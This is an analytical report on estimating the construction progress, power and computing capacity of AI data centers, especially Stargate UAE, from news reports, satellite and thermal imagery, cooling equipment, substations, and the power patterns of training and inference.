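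News since November 2025 mostly fits the forecast, though nearly all of it comes from people with a stake in the project. *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (Kamel, December 2025) reports a speech by Khaldoon Al Mubarak, the head of Mubadala, Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund. He said that the first 200 MW would be ready in the third quarter of 2026, that crews had poured more than 100,000 cubic meters of concrete, and that more than 5,000 workers were on site. He also showed a time-lapse video.

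A few months later, the contractor ALEC told the Dubai stock exchange that the building structures were up and that mechanical, electrical and plumbing work was well under way, according to Zawya's *ALEC says work is progressing on the first 200MW of Stargate*. This statement probably deserves more weight than a speech, because a listed company takes a legal risk when it misleads investors.

Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026) gives the most detailed account. Greg Jasmin, Khazna's chief commercial officer, said in August that within about 12 months of the announcement, crews had enclosed both buildings, placed equipment on the roofs and begun installation inside. He added that hundreds of pieces of equipment had reached the site before the war disrupted deliveries. A recent satellite image at 50-centimeter resolution would show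 whether the rooftop equipment is there, but the newest public image of the site predates his statement.

In mid-2026, officials quoted by TradeArabia promised a larger first phase of 500 MW before the end of the year. That would require three more 100 MW buildings, but there is no sign of them in Jasmin's account or the November 2025 picture, so the figure is probably a mistake.

The third quarter of 2026 ended without an announcement, so Al Mubarak's date was probably too early. In late October, Zanon still found it unclear how far the first phase had progressed. Epoch AI's date may still be right, depending partly on what "operational" means. Jasmin said Khazna would hand over capacity to its customers this year, but they may then need more time to install and test their servers.

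The customer also needs chips. Kamel reports that in November 2025 the United States authorized G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Humain's agreement with Nvidia allots 84 MW to about 27,000 chips. At the same ratio, 35,000 chips would draw about 110 MW, a little over half of the first phase's power. Unless later approvals have closed the gap, which they may have, the two buildings could open on time but run at about half capacity.

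Epoch AI has less evidence for when the site will reach the full gigawatt. In its optimistic case, crews start eight more 100 MW buildings together in December 2025 and finish them in a year and a half, as with the first two, and the site reaches 1 GW by the third quarter of 2027. It considers staggered starts more realistic, as at Stargate Abilene in Texas, and its median estimate is January 2028. To meet that date at a year and a half per building, crews would have had to begin the last one by about July 2026.

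Khazna's own numbers suggest that they did not. Jasmin told Khaleej Times that Khazna had almost 370 MW under construction and commissioning in the UAE. Without Ajman and the first two Abu Dhabi buildings, that leaves:

370 − 100 − 200 = 70 MW

This is less than one more 100 MW building, and the forecast assumes eight. The subtraction is not conclusive, because Jasmin may have counted only capacity that customers had already leased, and another company could be building the rest. But if construction had not begun on any of the eight by mid-August 2026, a year and a half of work would finish them in February 2028 at the earliest, and only if crews started all of them at once.

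G42 gave a later date from the start. In October 2025 it expected the full build-out of Stargate UAE to take three years, according to Kamel, which points to about October 2028. That now looks like the better estimate. Officials are also considering blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling to protect against attack, but Reuters could not establish how much these changes would affect construction times.

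### Why the start of operation is hard to see

The Federation considers electro-optical imagery better suited to monitoring construction than operation, partly because few large changes occur at a completed site. Recent images are also harder to obtain than old ones, which are little help in determining whether a site is running today.

Parked vehicles are one of the few things that do change. The Federation gives them little weight, since they show only that staff are probably on site. A large drop in their number might be more informative, because it would suggest that the builders have left. Khazna's operations team has a little over 230 specialists for more than 30 data centers, according to Khaleej Times, compared with the 5,000 workers who were building the first phase in Abu Dhabi. This sign would not work at a campus where crews go straight on to the next building, and in any case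 it gives no information about the servers. Continuing construction does not show that a site is not yet running, either. The Federation's analyst found signs of construction or upgrading at Colossus, in Memphis, when that site was already in operation.

Fans seem more promising because they have to turn when the servers produce heat, but it is hard to tell from a single still picture whether a fan is turning, and the Federation notes that analysts cannot determine fan speed. Drone video could show the movement, but a private analyst is unlikely to get permission to fly a drone over an AI campus in a country where drones have struck data centers. Any such video would probably come from the owner, who chooses what to film. Turning fans would also show only that the cooling was on, because engineers commonly test new cooling systems with banks of electric heaters before the servers arrive.

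Epoch AI sometimes uses ordinary imagery to judge whether a building is running. In a caption to a September 26, 2025 image of Stargate Abilene, it described the first two buildings as "likely fully operational". The word "likely" is appropriate because the image can show that the equipment is in place, but little else.

In the United States, a utility's statement may settle whether a campus was operating by a given date. According to the Federation, the Memphis power company stated in May 2025 that Colossus was receiving 150 MW, 142 MW of it through a new substation. No Gulf utility appears to have published anything similar about Stargate UAE.

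Exhaust gases are another possible sign of operation at sites that burn their own fuel. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) used TEMPO, a NASA instrument that measures air pollution over the contiguous United States every hour, to track emissions from Colossus 2. The site began running trailer-mounted gas turbines in late 2025 and had 69 by August 2026. The measurements showed nitrogen oxides rising as turbines were added, to levels far above those expected from the permit.

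The method can date a gradual start of operation, which is the information missing for Abu Dhabi, but it would be hard to use there. TEMPO does not cover the Gulf. Its pixels measure 2 by 4.5 kilometers, so the whole planned campus would fill only about three. Where power arrives over transmission lines, the exhaust comes from a power plant that also supplies other customers.

### Heat as a test of operation

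Thermal infrared imagery comes closest to a direct test of whether a campus is operating, but commercial images sharp enough to show single buildings are new. SatVu's first satellite, HotSat-1, launched in June 2023 and worked only until that December, according to ESA's *About HotSat-1*. The company then had no working satellite until HotSat-2, more than two years later.

The best-known thermal picture of a data center shows the bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. SatVu wrote in its announcement that the picture makes clear which parts of the site are active and which are dormant, and advertised it as a view of "near-real-time activity". But HotSat-1 took the picture, according to Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2*, so it was about two years old when SatVu published it in December 2025.

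Thomas Cobti, SatVu's vice president of business development, told Payload that thermal images can reveal when a data center switches on its air conditioning or when a substation begins to give off heat. Both claims are plausible, but SatVu sells the images. No independent study appears to have compared a thermal image of a data center with the site's actual power use at the time.

The evidence from another industry is somewhat better. SatVu's *Hot or Not* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the analysis firm AllSource used HotSat-2 heat images to confirm that the first production unit had started up at Golden Pass, a Texas terminal that liquefies natural gas for export. AllSource combined the images with other data and with observations of flaring, the burning of waste gas in open flames. A data center has no flames, so its start would be harder to confirm.

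HotSat-2's best resolution is 3.5 meters, so a chiller the size of a shipping container, roughly 12 meters by 2.4, would be about three pixels long and less than one pixel wide. Single chillers will therefore blur together, but a long row of them should appear as a warm strip. The Ajman site would cover about 8,000 pixels. It would cover only about ten in images from the Landsat satellites, whose thermal resolution is around 100 meters according to SatVu's *High resolution thermal data from space*. That is enough to suggest that something there is warm, but not to identify it.

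Hot desert ground reduces the contrast by day. Among the first HotSat-1 pictures were some of heat spreading from sun-drenched concrete parking lots in Las Vegas, as *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* recalls. An empty concrete yard in Abu Dhabi could presumably look just as hot on a summer afternoon. Nobody appears to have published measurements of this effect at a Gulf data center, but a rough calculation for Ajman gives an idea of its size. At full load, the site would release 100 MW from 100,000 square meters:

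100,000,000 watts ÷ 100,000 square meters = 1,000 watts per square meter

Strong midday sun delivers about the same amount of heat to the ground, so by day the data center and the desert around it would have similar amounts of heat to shed. At night the sun's heat stops while the servers keep running, so an image taken shortly before dawn should show the clearest contrast. The contrast will be smaller than the calculation suggests, because the fans carry most of the heat off as warm air and a thermal satellite mainly records the temperature of solid surfaces.

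Bare, dry desert ground cools a great deal between afternoon and dawn. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that a working data center may stay within a narrow temperature range all day, since its chips run and need cooling constantly. An analyst could therefore compare a thermal image taken in the afternoon with one from the following night. Active chillers and transformers should cool less than idle equipment, which should cool along with its surroundings.

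Measuring actual temperatures is more difficult. According to SatVu, HotSat-2 records mid-wave infrared at wavelengths of 3.7 to 5 micrometers at night and 4.5 to 5 during the day. The narrower daytime band presumably keeps out some of the reflected sunlight, which is stronger at shorter wavelengths. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) explains that satellites that measure sea temperature correct for water vapor by comparing two channels, near 11 and 12 micrometers, which HotSat-2 does not record. The paper is about faint warming of seawater, a harder target than a row of chillers. Water vapor matters less when an analyst compares objects within one image, because the air above them is nearly the same, than when the analyst compares images from a dry night and a humid one.

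In Abu Dhabi, an analyst could compare the campus's first two buildings with each other, since they should be much alike. One HotSat-2 scene covers 16 square kilometers, less than the planned campus but probably enough for both buildings. According to SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion*, the company's images can show whether a whole facility or only one area is live. If one building's chillers were warm before dawn and the other's were not, the first had probably started operating. If both looked alike, the analyst would need a night image from before the start to tell whether both were running or both idle.

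A single warm night would not prove that a campus is operating, because heater tests before handover also produce heat. Several warm nights over a month or two would be better evidence, since tests end and customers who have paid for chips want to use them. Heat lasting that long would date the start of operation to within a few weeks, but it would be little evidence of what the chips were computing.

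## Estimating power and computing capacity from cooling, substations and power plants

Analysts can also estimate a campus's computing capacity from its cooling equipment. The outdoor units must be able to remove the servers' heat on the hottest day, so their number and size indicate how much power is available to the servers. From that power, analysts can work out a likely number of chips and then the computing capacity. Substations, turbines and power plants set separate limits on the same figures.

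### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI gathered specifications for hundreds of cooling products and fitted formulas that relate a unit's cooling capacity to features visible from above: the number of fans, their diameter, and the floor space the unit takes up. Air-cooled chillers and cooling towers have separate formulas. Two further steps lead from cooling to power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead
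Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead corrects for heat from sources other than the servers, such as power supplies and lights. Total cooling capacity has to exceed IT power to remove this extra heat. Cooling capacity stays below facility power, presumably because facility power also includes the electricity that runs the cooling equipment. The overhead is therefore between 1 and the peak PUE.

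Outsiders can rarely observe peak PUE. Epoch AI assumes 1.2 for hyperscalers such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has evidence for a different value. It cites Uptime Institute's average of 1.44 for data centers of 30 MW or more and Google's 2025 average of 1.09. Because peak values should be slightly higher than averages, 1.4 may be a little low for an ordinary operator in a hot country.

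Epoch AI's worked example is Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska. A sharp picture of one building shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. From these features the model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. A permit document provides a check, because it puts the nominal flow of water at 144,480 gallons per minute. By industry convention, 3 gallons per minute correspond to one "cooling tower ton", and one ton removes 4,396 watts of heat:

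144,480 ÷ 3 = 48,160 tons
48,160 × 4,396 watts ≈ 211.7 MW

The two results differ by less than 1%, but the match is slightly weaker evidence than it seems because the permit gives a flow of water, not an amount of heat. The convention assumes that the water cools by 10 °F (5.6 °C) in the tower. If it cooled by 8 °C, the same flow would remove about 1.4 times as much heat.

Even a good estimate of cooling capacity can lead to a poor estimate of the servers' power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the IT power of each building at 79 MW, but dividing the 210.5 MW of cooling capacity by an overhead of 1 to 1.2 gives 175 to 210 MW. An analyst with only the picture and the formula would therefore have overestimated this building's IT power by a factor of at least 2.2. Spare towers, or towers that serve more than one building, could account for some of the difference.

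### How wrong the estimate can be

Product specifications suggest that a unit's true cooling capacity can be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts, depending on the conditions under which it runs. Epoch AI reports that it has not seen errors that large in practice. In the two cases where it learned the true cooling capacity, its estimates were nearly perfect. Where it had another estimate to compare with, such as one based on the number of chips, the model's estimate was 77% to 118% of that value. Further analysis suggests that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, which for an estimate of 100 MW means a true value between 71 and 140 MW.

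The range from 77% to 118% probably overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI adjusted the model after seeing these comparisons. The largest error was higher before the adjustment. A stricter test would use sites that were not used in the adjustment.

Analysts can reduce the error by combining sources. For Stargate Abilene, in Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of facility power per building, some from direct reports of capacity and others from its own cooling and chip models. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, or from 5% below to 29% above the 147 MW that Epoch AI judged most trustworthy.

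A check came later. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* quotes Oracle's Clay Magouyrk, who told investors in September 2026 that Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings, representing 618 MW, to its customer:

618 ÷ 6 = 103 MW per building

This matches the IT power that Crusoe, a company involved in the project, reported earlier. Together with the 147 MW, it implies a peak PUE of 1.43. The agreement is good evidence of the site's designed capacity but weaker evidence for the cooling model, since Oracle and Crusoe may both have been quoting the same design figure.

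Combining sources helps little if the analyst misidentifies the equipment. Epoch AI mistakenly estimated 1.5 GW for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, about four times the 369 MW of IT power that its *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now gives for the first building. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft announces world's most powerful AI data center* describes hot water flowing in a closed loop to cooling fins on each side of the building, where 172 fans, each 20 feet (6.1 meters) across, cool it before it returns to the chips. The confusion is understandable because, from above, those fans could easily pass for the 5.5-meter fans of the Omaha towers.

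Dry fans remove much less heat than cooling tower fans, however, because evaporating water carries off far more heat than blowing dry air over metal. If all 172 serve the first building, each accounts for about 2 MW of IT power, compared with 15 MW of cooling for each fan in Omaha. Applying a cooling tower formula to dry fans will therefore give an estimate several times too high.

Epoch AI's forecasts for Fairwater have also changed. *Microsoft's Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected 3.3 GW for four buildings by late 2027, roughly a gigawatt each, and described these estimates as more speculative than its others. Epoch AI's current entry puts the second building at about the same power as the first and forecasts 2.26 GW of IT power across 11 buildings in the second quarter of 2028. Microsoft has changed its design in the meantime, so error explains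 only part of the revision.

### From megawatts to chips

When the number of chips is public, the calculation can start from the chips:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × IT overhead

Server power per chip includes a share of the processors, memory and networking in the same server. The IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers the rest of the IT equipment. Epoch AI trusts this method more than the cooling model, but companies rarely publish the number of chips at a site.

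Abilene is an exception. Each building should hold about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the Blackwell generation, to which the GB300 systems planned for Abu Dhabi also belong:

103,000,000 watts ÷ 50,000 = 2,060 watts per chip
2,060 ÷ 1.14 ≈ 1,810 watts per chip for the servers alone

The chips also determine the computing capacity:

Operations per second = number of chips × operations per second per chip
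H100-equivalents = operations per second ÷ 1.979 × 10^15

The speed of a chip comes from the manufacturer's data sheet. Nvidia normally quotes speeds "with sparsity", which doubles the figure by assuming that the chip can skip many of the calculations. Most large training runs do not use sparsity, so Epoch AI halves the number. For the H100, this reduces the data sheet figure of 3.958 × 10^15 to 1.979 × 10^15. An analyst who halved the figure for only one of the two chips being compared would be wrong by a factor of two. For one Abilene building, Epoch AI estimates 127,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2.5 per chip.

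Usually neither the type nor the number of chips is public. Epoch AI then infers the type from its estimates of which chips the owner has acquired, and assumes that a chip goes into service one quarter after its sale. For a Microsoft site that opened by the second quarter of 2025, for example, it assumes Nvidia's B200. It can then estimate the number of chips:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

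The server overhead is the ratio of a server's total power to the power of its AI chips. For non-Nvidia chips, Epoch AI uses a single factor of 1.74 to cover both overheads, so one with a listed power of 1,000 watts would need 1,740 watts of IT power.

The type of chip can matter more than the error in the power estimate. At Google's site in Omaha, Epoch AI assigns 79 MW of IT power to each building but very different computing capacities:

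| Omaha building | In operation | H100-equivalents | Per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building 1 | April 2024 | 40,000 | 510 |
| Building 2 | November 2024 | 48,000 | 610 |
| Building 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 111,000 | 1,400 |
| Building 5 | July 2028 (projection) | 401,000 | 5,100 |

Building 3 has nearly three times the computing capacity of Building 1 on the same power, and the projected fifth building would have ten times as much. An image would show little of this difference, and even less if Google put new chips into an old hall.

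### A 200 MW phase in Abu Dhabi

The 200 MW figure for the first phase of Stargate UAE appears to come from company announcements, since Epoch AI has not identified the cooling equipment there. Analysts might now be able to count the cooling units in a new satellite image at 30-centimeter resolution.

The expected number of cooling units depends heavily on the type of cooling. With 200 MW of IT power and an overhead between 1 and 1.4, the site would need 200 to 280 MW of cooling. That would take seven to ten towers like Omaha's, or more than 90 dry fans like Fairwater's.

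Suppose the analyst identified the equipment correctly and the cooling model gave 200 MW. With an error of a factor of 1.4, the true value would probably lie between:

200 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 143 MW
200 × 1.4 = 280 MW

An analyst who did not know which generation of chips was inside would have to consider both densities in Epoch AI's projections, 1,265 H100-equivalents per MW for the first phase and 2,021 for the finished site:

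| IT power | At 1,265 per MW | At 2,021 per MW |
|---|---|---|
| 143 MW | 181,000 | 289,000 |
| 200 MW | 253,000 | 404,000 |
| 280 MW | 354,000 | 566,000 |

The extremes, 181,000 and 566,000 H100-equivalents, differ by a factor of about three. The partners have named GB300 systems, so the middle column applies to the first phase, and the highest plausible value falls to 354,000.

The reported export allowance of 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year provides a cross-check. If these are GB300s and each needs as much power as a chip in Abilene, then:

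100,000 × 2,060 watts = 206 MW
100,000 × 2.54 = 254,000 H100-equivalents

Both results are within 3% of Epoch AI's 200 MW and 253,000, so one year's allowance would fill the first phase almost exactly. The agreement is not independent confirmation, because Epoch AI lists chip availability among the bases of its estimate and may have started from the same 100,000.

The purchases that Washington has approved are harder to convert into megawatts, because the word "chip" is ambiguous. According to Epoch AI, a GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 processors, and people in the industry often mix up the names. If the GB300 follows the same pattern, the November 2025 approval for the equivalent of 35,000 GB300 chips could mean either 35,000 or 70,000 processors. At 2,060 watts each, they would draw 72 or 144 MW. The previous section's estimate of 110 MW, which used the ratio in Humain's agreement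 with Nvidia, lies between the two. Either way, the approved chips would draw less than 200 MW.

Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026) reports that Yousef Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, announced the arrival of a first batch of the chips in May, with more shipments on the way. He did not give a number, so his statement is better evidence of the type of chip than of the quantity.

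Cost is weak evidence of whether the "1 GW" of the full Stargate UAE cluster means IT power or facility power. Epoch AI's cost model assumes $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for construction. The cost is typically $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power. Reuters gives $30 billion for the full cluster, which fits the facility reading. But the UAE's AI minister put the cost at more than $30 billion, and an official estimate may leave out some of the hardware. This evidence is a reason to keep both readings open, but not to reject Epoch AI's.

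### Summer heat and spare equipment

The cooling model also needs a correction for climate, because an air-cooled chiller removes less heat as the outdoor air gets hotter. Manufacturers commonly rate these chillers at an outdoor temperature of 35 °C, but summer afternoons in Abu Dhabi are often well above 40 °C.

The loss varies by product, so these figures are only illustrative. If chillers lost a tenth of their rated capacity on the hottest afternoons, a builder who needed 200 MW of cooling would have to install 11% more of them than in a mild climate. An analyst counting them at their standard rating would estimate 222 MW. If the loss were a fifth, the estimate would be 250 MW.

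Both figures are within the factor of 1.4, but they are always too high. Random errors partly cancel when an analyst adds up ten buildings, but an error from climate would affect all ten in the same way. For a full gigawatt, a loss of a tenth would make the estimate about 110 MW too high.

Liquid-cooled AI servers have the opposite effect. They can accept warmer water than older servers, so each chiller does less work per megawatt of servers and can serve more of them. Cooling methods can also change with the weather. At Fairwater, a tenth of the servers use outside air and switch to water only on the hottest days, according to Tom's Hardware. Without the chiller's specifications, an analyst of Gulf sites cannot tell which effect is larger, and should probably allow for more error than Epoch AI reports for its mostly American sites.

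Hot weather also raises the peak PUE, so the site needs more electricity for the same servers. For 200 MW of IT power, Epoch AI's default PUE of 1.4 gives 280 MW of facility power, while the 1.3 it calls typical gives 260 MW. The 280 MW happens to equal the upper limit for IT power above, but that limit includes an allowance for error, not the extra electricity a site needs to keep its servers running.

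The war is another reason to expect spare equipment, because the dispersed sites that the UAE is considering would have duplicated power and cooling, according to Zanon. A 200 MW site with two complete cooling systems would look like 400 MW to an analyst who assumed that it needed every unit. Checking the substations would not reveal the mistake, because the power supply would be duplicated too. The number of halls would be a better guide, as Khazna appears to build in units of about 100 MW. Two buildings with enough cooling for 400 MW would more likely have spare equipment than a design twice as dense as the one in Ajman.

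### Substations, turbines and generators

A site cannot use more electricity than its lines, substations and generators can supply, so their capacity can set an upper limit on the estimate. At xAI's Colossus in Memphis, the local utility published the capacity of two substations, one of 8 MW and a planned one of 150 MW. The Federation of American Scientists had no figure for another substation southeast of the building, but inferred a capacity of about 150 MW because it was about as large as the planned one.

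The utility's figures support this. Its new substation supplied 142 MW in May 2025, and xAI had asked for another 150 MW, for which the utility was building a substation:

8 + 142 + 150 = 300 MW

This equals the site's published capacity. Epoch AI's cooling estimates for Colossus ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, so the substations gave a much more precise estimate. But the method worked because the utility had published a figure for a similar substation nearby. The Federation itself considers exact estimates from imagery unlikely to be feasible.

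Estimates based on substations can also be too low. In spring 2025, an estimate based only on Colossus's grid connection would have left out the output of the 35 gas turbines on the site. After complaints, xAI began to remove the unpermitted ones. In July it received approval for 15 permanent turbines, and a satellite image from October 2025 showed 12. An analyst has to know the turbine model to convert such a count into megawatts, because gas turbines range from a few megawatts on a trailer to several hundred in a power plant.

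At Abilene the different kinds of evidence fit together, though not perfectly. Eight buildings at 147 MW each would need:

8 × 147 = 1,176 MW

The site has two substations, of 200 MW and 1 GW, and their combined 1,200 MW is just enough. Epoch AI judged the smaller one sufficient for the first two buildings, but these would need 294 MW in the hottest hour (147 MW each). Either the on-site gas turbines would have to supply the rest, or the substation can carry more than its nominal 200 MW.

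Builders often size the grid connection for the finished campus, so its capacity is good evidence of what the owner intends but greatly exceeds what the site can use today. In Wisconsin, the regional grid operator MISO was planning for 1,480 MW of Microsoft load in Mount Pleasant in 2026, while Epoch AI estimated that only 369 MW of IT power was operating by that summer. In Saudi Arabia, Humain's loan covers substations and lines for up to 1 GW, but known construction in the country amounts to 100 MW.

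By contrast, the total capacity of a site's backup generators is closer to a minimum for its power demand than to an estimate, because the largest AI data centers increasingly have only partial backup. Without public permits for Gulf sites, analysts also have to count the generators in an image and assume a capacity for each.

| Evidence | What it limits | Main reasons for error |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling units | IT power the site can support | Wrong type of cooling; spare units; hot climate |
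| Substations and lines | Power the grid can deliver | Capacity for later phases; other customers; turbines on site |
| Gas turbines | Power the site can generate | Unknown model; units held in reserve |
| Backup generators | Roughly the minimum size of the site | Partial backup; spare units |
| Chip purchases | Servers the owner can install | Ambiguous names; chips meant for other sites |

### The plants behind the Abu Dhabi campus

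For the Abu Dhabi campus, the power plants are easier to identify than the power lines. MEED's *AI accelerates UAE power generation projects sector* (2025) describes a program of 36 billion dirhams ($9.8 billion) consisting of a solar and battery complex, a gas plant at Al Dhafra, and new grid infrastructure. Two state-linked companies, the energy group Taqa and the power purchaser EWEC, confirmed the program on April 3, 2025, six weeks before the two presidents unveiled the campus. The existing nuclear plant at Barakah and older gas plants also feed the grid.

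The solar complex combines 5.2 GW of panels with 19 GWh of batteries and should deliver 1 GW around the clock from 2027. The design is plausible because the panels can produce the 24 GWh needed each day in the equivalent of 4.6 hours of full sun, and the batteries can supply 1 GW for 19 hours.

According to Zanon, the 1 GW gas plant at Al Dhafra is intended specifically for data centers. MEED's *Taqa and Ewec sign Dhafra OCGT and grid contracts* describes it as an open-cycle plant. Such plants burn more fuel per unit of electricity than combined-cycle plants but start quickly, so operators often use them for peaks and shortages. Taqa and EWEC said the plant and the grid works would support the solar complex, so the turbines may run mostly when solar panels and batteries can't meet demand.

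This matters for how much computing the new plants could support. If solar and gas both ran continuously, they would provide 2 GW, and if the gas plant were mainly a reserve, closer to 1 GW. At a peak PUE of 1.43, the ratio at the Stargate sites in Abilene and Shackelford County, Texas, the new supply would be enough for:

2 ÷ 1.43 ≈ 1.4 GW of IT power
1 ÷ 1.43 ≈ 0.7 GW of IT power

Abu Dhabi's hotter summers would probably raise the ratio and lower both figures. Even the higher figure is only slightly above Stargate UAE's 1 GW. The campus's remaining 4 GW would need other plants, and Zanon describes everything beyond the first phase as still only planned. The government may well announce more capacity, but the program so far is consistent with a cluster of about 1 GW and gives little support to the 5 GW figure.

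Observing power plants reveals almost nothing about the first 200 MW. The UAE consumed about 173 TWh of electricity in 2025, an average of nearly 20 GW, and a first phase with 280 MW of facility power would add about 1.4% to that. Existing plants can probably supply it, and the increase would be too small to notice by watching them. The main solar complex isn't due until after the first phase, so the start of the new plants won't show when the data center starts either.

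The public record is weakest on the link between these plants and the campus. Zawya's *TAQA and EWEC announce financial closing* states that Taqa's transmission company will build grid infrastructure to connect the new generation to "new sources of energy demand", but does not name the customers. No public document appears to identify the line or substation that will serve the campus. Electricity from all the plants mixes in the grid, so even a complete list of them would give an upper limit for the national total, not for the supply to one site.

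Imagery could supply some of the missing information. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty with technical annexes, argues that a data center with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much power as a small city, and that the equipment that delivers this power is easy to see from orbit. Even public imagery shows the transmission lines serving aluminum smelters and desalination plants, and these facilities need comparable amounts of power.

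Both kinds of plant are common in the Gulf, so a new high-voltage line may lead to one of them instead of an AI campus. An analyst would have to trace the line to the campus, then use the line's towers and cables to estimate how much power it can carry. The utility would know how much power the line actually carries, but Koopmanschap and Barten point out that power monitoring depends on the utility's cooperation, and the utilities in Abu Dhabi belong to the same state that sponsors the campus.

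### What imagery cannot supply

According to the Federation of American Scientists, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who have both studied the spread of computing power for AI, argued in late 2024 that satellite imagery has limited use for tracking computing power because the number, type and power consumption of chips are hard to determine from it. The Federation concedes that images taken in reflected sunlight cannot show hardware indoors, but says imagery is still valuable for independently checking visible infrastructure and construction, and for broad estimates of capacity.

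Heim and Pilz are right that satellite imagery can't identify the type of chip, and later work has strengthened their case. On Epoch AI's figures, the computing capacity of the Omaha buildings could vary by up to ten times at the same power, depending on when Google fills them. Higher-resolution imagery would not settle which chips are inside. Epoch AI gets the type from sales, ownership and company statements, and uses imagery only for the power and the date.

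Even an accurate power figure is not enough to estimate the number of chips without knowing their type. Colossus runs over 200,000 processors on 300 MW, according to Tom's Hardware, or about 1,500 watts of facility power per chip. A building in Abilene needs about 2,940 watts per chip, so 300 MW would supply about 102,000 chips of the kind used there, though each does more work.

Their objection about power now looks too pessimistic for capacity, at least at large sites with visible cooling and other sources to compare. At Abilene, the highest of six estimates was 29% above the figure Epoch AI chose, and the substations in Memphis matched the published total. The objection still holds for power consumption. The Federation describes Epoch AI's results as approximations of capacity, not measurements of the energy a site uses, partly because fan speed is not visible in images. An image of two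 buildings in Abu Dhabi with 280 MW of cooling on their roofs would look the same whether the servers inside were drawing 200 MW or 20 MW.

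## Telling training from inference

An analyst who has estimated a campus's computing capacity still does not know what the owner uses it for. AI companies use their chips mainly for training and inference. Training creates or improves a model by adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what it produces. Inference is running a finished model to answer questions, write code or do other work.

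The largest stage of training is usually pre-training, a single job that occupies tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months and uses an enormous collection of text and other data. Developers then refine the model in smaller jobs. Training and inference differ most clearly in their physical characteristics when the training is pre-training and the inference serves users who are waiting for an answer.

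### Buildings and cooling

A hall that trains models can look the same from above as one that serves them. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150 MW Meta site that houses about 83,000 Nvidia GB200 chips in five buildings. Meta planned the site's power supply around pre-training, the most demanding use, but can run either training or inference there. The buildings are Meta's traditional air-cooled type, without a central liquid cooling system. The chips need liquid cooling, but racks next to the servers cool the liquid indoors, so an analyst would see an ordinary data center.

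The equipment that sets a training site apart is also indoors. At the Meta site, a "back-end" network connects the chips at 800 gigabits per second each, through three layers of switches. It takes 8% to 9% of the site's power, or about 12 to 13.5 MW. A "front-end" network handles general traffic at a quarter of that speed per chip. A site meant only for inference could run on a much smaller back-end network. Even an image of the bare foundations would not show which network a hall will get, because the switches and cables arrive after the roof is on.

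Backup generators are a slightly better clue. Training software regularly saves the model's state, so a job can resume after a power cut with little lost work, while users of a chat service notice an outage at once. A site with few generators might therefore be for training. The clue is still weak, because an operator with several sites can send its users' requests elsewhere during an outage, and the largest AI data centers increasingly have only partial backup.

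### Why the load swings in training

The two uses differ most in how their demand for electricity changes over time. Choukse, Warrier and colleagues (2025), in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, a paper by staff of Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, explain the pattern in training. Each chip holds a copy or a part of the same model, and all of them repeat the same cycle:

1. Each chip processes its own small portion of the data and calculates how the parameters should change to reduce the model's errors. The chip runs at close to its maximum power.
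2. The chips exchange these corrections over the back-end network and combine them. Most of their circuits have little to do while they wait, and power can fall close to the idle level.
3. Every chip applies the combined corrections. The next portion of data arrives, and power jumps back up.

During training, no chip can begin the next round until the slowest has finished, so they all pause together and power use dips. The interval between dips ranges from under a second to tens of seconds, depending on the job. Saving the model's state causes further, less frequent dips. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that an H100's power falls by 80% almost instantly when a communication phase begins.

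The swing at a whole site depends on how much of its power goes to the AI chips. Choukse and colleagues put their share at more than half of a server's power, and Ardestani and colleagues at more than 70% of a rack's. If all the chips in the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE worked on one job and their power dropped by 80%, the site's load would fall by:

200 MW × 0.5 × 0.8 = 80 MW
200 MW × 0.7 × 0.8 = 112 MW

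These are rough figures for an extreme case, because the 80% comes from an older chip and owners often divide a site among several jobs. Four equal jobs with unsynchronized pauses would produce a typical swing about half as large as one job using the whole site.

Inference has no common rhythm. Requests arrive at different moments, and separate groups of chips answer them. At the roughly 2,060 watts per chip estimated for Abilene, 200 MW would supply about 97,000 chips, or 1,350 racks of 72. If the power of each rack varied at random by 40% around its average, the variation of the whole site would be:

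40% ÷ √1,350 ≈ 1.1%, or about 2 MW

Random fluctuations in inference racks mostly cancel out, while the pauses in a training job add up. Over hours, though, inference load varies a great deal because it follows demand, rising when people work and falling when they sleep.

There are fewer published measurements of training power swings than the number of papers suggests. Choukse and colleagues show the power draw of a large training job on H100 racks, which varies mostly at 0.2 to 3 cycles per second. They report that a single data center's load can swing by tens of megawatts. *Switching-Reference Voltage Control for Distribution Systems with AI-Training Data Centers* (2026) gives a higher figure, up to hundreds of megawatts within seconds, but appears to show the same power trace. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) notes the lack of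 real-world data and uses three typical load shapes: brief dips when chips synchronize, bursts of computing with short idle gaps, and a square wave alternating between high and low power.

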